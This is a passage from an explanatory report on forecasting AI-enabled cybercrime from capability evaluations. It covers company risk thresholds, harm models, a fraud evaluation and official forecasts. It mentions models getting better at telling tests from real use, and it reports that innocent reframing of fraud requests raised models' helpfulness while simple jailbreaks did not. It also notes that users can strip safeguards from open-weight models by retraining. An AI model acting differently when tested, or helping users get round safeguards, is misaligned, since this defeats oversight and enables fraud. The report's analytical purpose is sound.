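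Bengio and colleagues call the difficulty of measuring AI's hacking ability a major evidence gap. A score is too high if the model saw the answers during training, and too low if the testers fail to bring out the model's full ability. Outside researchers have reportedly added software around some models and got better results than the pre-release tests had shown. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use. A success therefore proves that a model can do a task under the test conditions, but a failure doesn't rule out that ability.

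### How companies turn scores into thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last published in full in April 2025, sets two thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, and it then needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

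OpenAI came close to using the upper threshold in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was Critical. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, which explains how it meets new laws in California and the European Union and has separate risk tiers for cyberattacks. At the time of its publication, OpenAI (2026) still described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach.

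Anthropic used to have a similar system. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, tied each level of capability to required safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put those safeguards in place. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and, according to its version history, revised it three more times by the end of May. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, centres on a safety roadmap and on risk reports that outsiders review, and it moves the old safety levels to an appendix. A written report can include more evidence about what attackers are doing than a pass mark can, but frequent rule changes make it harder to compare one model's result with the next.

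Google DeepMind's threshold comes closest to describing harm. Under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the critical level if it provides enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm depends on how likely an attack is, so a test score alone can't show whether a model has reached this level.

Jackson and colleagues criticise such thresholds for relying on undefined words like "meaningful" and "sufficient", and for treating risk as either present or absent. They also object that companies often compare a new model with older models rather than with methods that don't use AI. Two companies use a comparison that would matter to a criminal. Magic, which develops AI for programming, set one of its thresholds at a tenfold fall in the cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking into critical infrastructure.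 Meta's threshold for fraud requires a model to run a whole scam for much less than the same service costs on the black market.

### Attempts, success and loss

The yearly harm from a type of crime is the product of three numbers:

harm = attempts × success rate × loss per success

Suppose criminals make 10,000 calls a year to company help desks, pretending to be employees who forgot their passwords. If 1% of the calls succeed and each success costs the targeted company $50,000, the harm is $5 million a year. An AI tool that doubled the success rate would double the harm if nothing else changed.

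| Factor | What an evaluation can measure | What a forecaster also needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | The time and money that one attempt takes | How many criminals would switch, and what their present methods cost |
| Success rate | Whether the model can do particular steps under test conditions | The user's skill, the victim's defences and the steps outside the test |
| Loss per success | Very little | How much victims have, and how often banks recover the money |

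The factors also affect one another. If criminals made twice as many calls, help desks might become suspicious and the success rate might fall by half, leaving the harm at $5 million. Something similar seems to have happened with phishing emails, where filters stopped most of the increase.

### A risk model of nine kinds of attack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) try to estimate all these factors. They split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year. They apply the formula to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 to espionage by a leading state. Six involve criminals, and the other three involve states or groups with similar resources.

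For each kind of attack, the team first estimated yearly losses without AI, using data from police, government agencies and security companies. It then broke the attack into steps and assumed that every step must succeed. If an attack has five steps that each succeed 60% of the time, it succeeds 7.8% of the time. If AI raised one step to 90%, the attack would succeed 11.7% of the time, and if AI raised all five, it would succeed 59% of the time. An AI that scores well on one skill can therefore add little to the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

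The researchers then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. They took the tasks from Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench, which has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. They relied on expert judgement because no data connect a score on these tests to a number of crimes.

Nine of the 43 invited cybersecurity experts agreed to take part. They gave a best guess and a plausible range for each factor, discussed their reasons in a workshop and then revised their answers. This took so much work that they covered only ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight kinds of attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates by simulating five experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the ranges and multiplied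 them to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

Expected losses were higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine cases, and those from amateur phishing rose the most. Expected losses fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues found that the method also contributed, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. This excluded some of the rare, very large losses and lowered the average.

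The human experts agreed much more about the chance of success than about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. Their disagreement about the last three grew as the AI's test tasks became harder. This may be partly because a probability, unlike the other quantities, can't exceed 100%. Still, success is the factor that evaluations measure best, and knowing a test score did little to settle their disagreement about the rest. For small-business ransomware, the human experts predicted a far larger increase in losses than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

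The evidence for the phishing result is especially weak. Neither set of tests includes a task that involves deceiving people, so this increase, the largest in the study, depends on using hacking scores to guess how well a model writes emails.

The calculation also assumes that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI, that safeguards do not stop them and that defenders do not respond. It therefore estimates the harm after complete adoption and leaves out the chance that criminals never adopt the technique, as happened with most of the early demonstrations. Murray and colleagues warn against reading their numbers as a forecast or using them directly for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could identify exactly where they disagree.

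### A network of probabilities

Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to the variables it influences. Each variable has probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. When new evidence changes the probabilities for one variable, a program recalculates the others. The same network can combine test scores, threat-intelligence reports and expert opinion, and its users can give an expert's opinion the same weight as a chosen number of observations.

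Their phishing example connects the quality of AI writing, the strength of email filters and other factors to the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. They don't calculate a probability, but invented numbers can show how the calculation would work. Suppose that filters block 90% of phishing emails, and that employees open 20% of the well-written ones they receive and 10% of the badly written ones. If AI raises the well-written share from 30% to 80%, the proportion of all phishing emails that employees open rises from 1.3% to 1.8%. If filters then improve to block 93%, the proportion falls back to about 1.3%, a change that a forecast based only on a test of AI writing would miss.

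A network's estimates are only as accurate as the numbers entered into it. The evidence Jackson and colleagues review includes the click rates from the SNAP_R experiment and from Heiding's trial with volunteers. If someone entered the 54% from Heiding's trial as the success rate of real attacks, every result that depended on it would be far too high. The example also stops when the employee opens the email, so it would need more variables to estimate losses.

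### Attack costs and help with fraud

A 2025 study from Google DeepMind, by Mikel Rodriguez and colleagues, focuses on the resources an attack requires. The researchers identified seven typical attack sequences from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and looked for resource-intensive steps that AI might make easier. They then built 50 test tasks around the stages of an attack.

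Suppose an attack costs $700 for researching the victim and $300 for sending messages. Making the messages free would reduce the total cost by 30%, while cutting the cost of research by 90% would reduce it by 63%. A test of research skills would therefore be more informative about future attempts than a test of messaging skills. A criminal's decision also depends on the expected income and the price of a substitute.

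The UK AI Security Institute's fraud evaluation of February 2026 measured how much models help with fraud. Mai and colleagues put 12 requests to each model in a single conversation, two for each of six stages from planning a fraud to expanding it. They tested 20,088 combinations of model, request and other conditions. When scored on the information they gave, 67.5% of responses got 1 or 2 out of 6, meaning a refusal or nothing better than a basic web search. Only 7.5% got 4 or more, which required detailed guidance with solutions to likely problems. Experts judged how the responses compared with a web search, and the researchers did not have anyone attempt the same tasks with only a search engine.

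When the researchers presented the same requests as innocent, for example as preparation for a talk on security, average scores rose by 0.86 points for usable material and 1.20 for information. The simple jailbreaks they tried had no measurable effect. With innocent wording, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest predicted score for usable material (1.45), and a small Llama model retrained to remove its safeguards had the highest (3.26). The Llama model was far less capable than Claude, so the test must have measured willingness to help at least as much as ability. A low score is therefore good evidence that a model's safeguards resisted these particular requests, but it doesn't reliably show what the model could do without them.

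### Two official forecasts

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published two forecasts of how AI would change cyberattacks, one in January 2024 covering the following two years and one in May 2025 covering the period to 2027. The NCSC defines its probability terms as percentages, so "almost certain" means at least 95% and "unlikely" means 25% to 35%. This makes its forecasts easier to score than a claim that something is only a matter of time.

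| Forecast | Published | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI almost certain to increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years | January 2024 | Impossible to confirm |
| AI would help attackers with research on targets and with deceiving people | January 2024 | Right for phishing |
| Advanced uses unlikely before 2025, and mostly limited to well-resourced attackers | January 2024 | Right about the date, partly wrong about the attackers |
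| Attackers would exploit newly published flaws even faster | May 2025 | Probably right |
| Fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 | May 2025 | Right so far |

The NCSC was most confident about the first forecast, which is also the hardest to check. Bengio and colleagues judge that AI very likely contributed to the growth of phishing and deepfakes, but that its part in data theft was limited and probably secondary to other causes. They say a firmer answer isn't possible because incident reports are rarely enough to attribute a trend to AI with confidence, and because there is little systematic data on how common or severe AI-assisted crime is.

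In 2024 the NCSC thought that advanced attacks would require good training data and AI expertise. The extortionist of June 2025 needed neither, because Claude Code was already on sale. The NCSC got the date right but did not anticipate that an ordinary commercial product would make the technique available to a single criminal.

The forecast about full automation expires in less than a month. The break-in at Hugging Face comes closest to fulfilling it, but nobody intended that break-in as an attack. In the criminal cases that companies have described in detail, a person still chose the targets or set the goals.

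### A worked forecast

This example, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how a forecaster could combine the lessons of past cases. Suppose that in January 2027 researchers publish a program that phones help desks and persuades staff to reset passwords. In tests on volunteers, it succeeds in 40% of calls. The forecaster wants to predict whether anyone will document a criminal use by January 2029.

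The forecaster starts with a base rate, the share of earlier techniques that criminals adopted within two years of a demonstration, and then adjusts it for three features that seem to have affected adoption in the past. Each adjustment multiplies the odds of adoption.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Substitute: human callers already do this cheaply | × 0.3 | × 0.5 | × 0.8 |
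| Packaging: ready-made products for automated calls exist | × 2 | × 4 | × 6 |
| Access: safeguards block some users | × 0.5 | × 0.8 | × 1 |
| Chance of a documented use within two years | 2% | 22% | 62% |

In the central case, 15% corresponds to odds of 0.18. Multiplying by 0.5, 4 and 0.8 gives odds of 0.28, or a 22% chance. The range is very wide because the outer columns assume that the forecaster is wrong in the same direction on every estimate. If the errors were independent, a narrower range of perhaps 10% to 40% would be reasonable, but similar techniques often share obstacles.

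A first use would still not mean much harm. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a first use leads to common use within the two years, and that common use would add 2,000 calls to the yearly 10,000, with the same 1% success rate. Common use would then cause $1 million of extra harm a year. The chance of common use is 22% × 20%, or about 4.4%, so the expected extra harm is about $44,000 a year.

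A forecaster who replaced the real success rate with the laboratory's 40% would predict total losses of $200 million instead of $5 million. But an average of $44,000 doesn't show the bad outcomes. If the program tripled the number of calls and doubled their success rate, losses would reach $30 million. A useful forecast would give the chance of that outcome as well as the average.

The laboratory result prompted the calculation but hardly affects it. A second test could matter more if it measured one of the inputs in the table. For example, if the program ran well on a laptop with an open-weight model, safeguards would block fewer users. If it cost more per call than a human caller, the adjustment for the substitute should be lower.

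### The dispute over what evaluations are for

Sceptics think evaluations lead people to overestimate future crime. Hughes and colleagues base this view on what criminals discuss and buy. Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) that tests of ability ignore whether a model lowers costs, removes barriers to entry or allows attacks to scale. The three models they tested usually complied with harmful requests but were only moderately accurate on complex tasks.

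Defenders of evaluations reply that a test need not predict crime, because its purpose is to establish the limits of what is possible. This is a good argument when a model succeeds. If it can break into a well-defended network, companies and governments know that such an attack is possible and can prepare for it. The argument is weaker when a model fails, since testers may have missed abilities that an attacker would later find. OpenAI recognised this difficulty in its announcement about Astra, and acted because it could not rule out that the model had the dangerous ability.

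Another defence of the tests is that safeguards prevent the harm they predict. If a company finds a dangerous ability, blocks it and no crime follows, the warning may look like a false alarm even though it helped prevent the crime. This probably explains some of the gap for recent models, since the hacking cases that Anthropic investigated did not involve its strongest ones. But it can't explain the gap for older systems such as SNAP_R and MalGAN, which had no safeguards.

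Open-weight models offer a partial test of this defence because users can remove their safeguards by retraining. If safeguards on closed models are holding criminals back, misuse should rise once open-weight models reach the same ability. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That estimate is for general ability, and the lag for hacking could be longer or shorter.

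Criminals also need time and equipment to use an open-weight model well, so their delay is longer than three months. Even so, a safeguard on a closed model probably gives months of protection rather than years. That can be long enough to fix a particular set of software flaws, but not to replace the old systems many organisations still run. So far, most documented criminals who used agents have chosen closed commercial models despite the safeguards and the risk of a ban.

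Defenders also argue that past delays are a poor guide because criminals are adopting AI faster. The short lags of recent years overstate this change, because a lag can be measured only once criminals have adopted a technique, and the slow cases haven't reached that point. But ready-made agents have removed a real obstacle, so a forecaster who relied only on the record from before 2022 would probably overestimate how long adoption takes.

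The two sides are partly answering different questions. A company can't easily take back a model after releasing it, especially if it publishes the weights, so a small chance of very serious harm may justify strong safeguards. A police force deciding how many fraud investigators to hire needs to know what most criminals will do next year. A test result can therefore be a good reason to delay a release without giving the police much reason to expect more crime.
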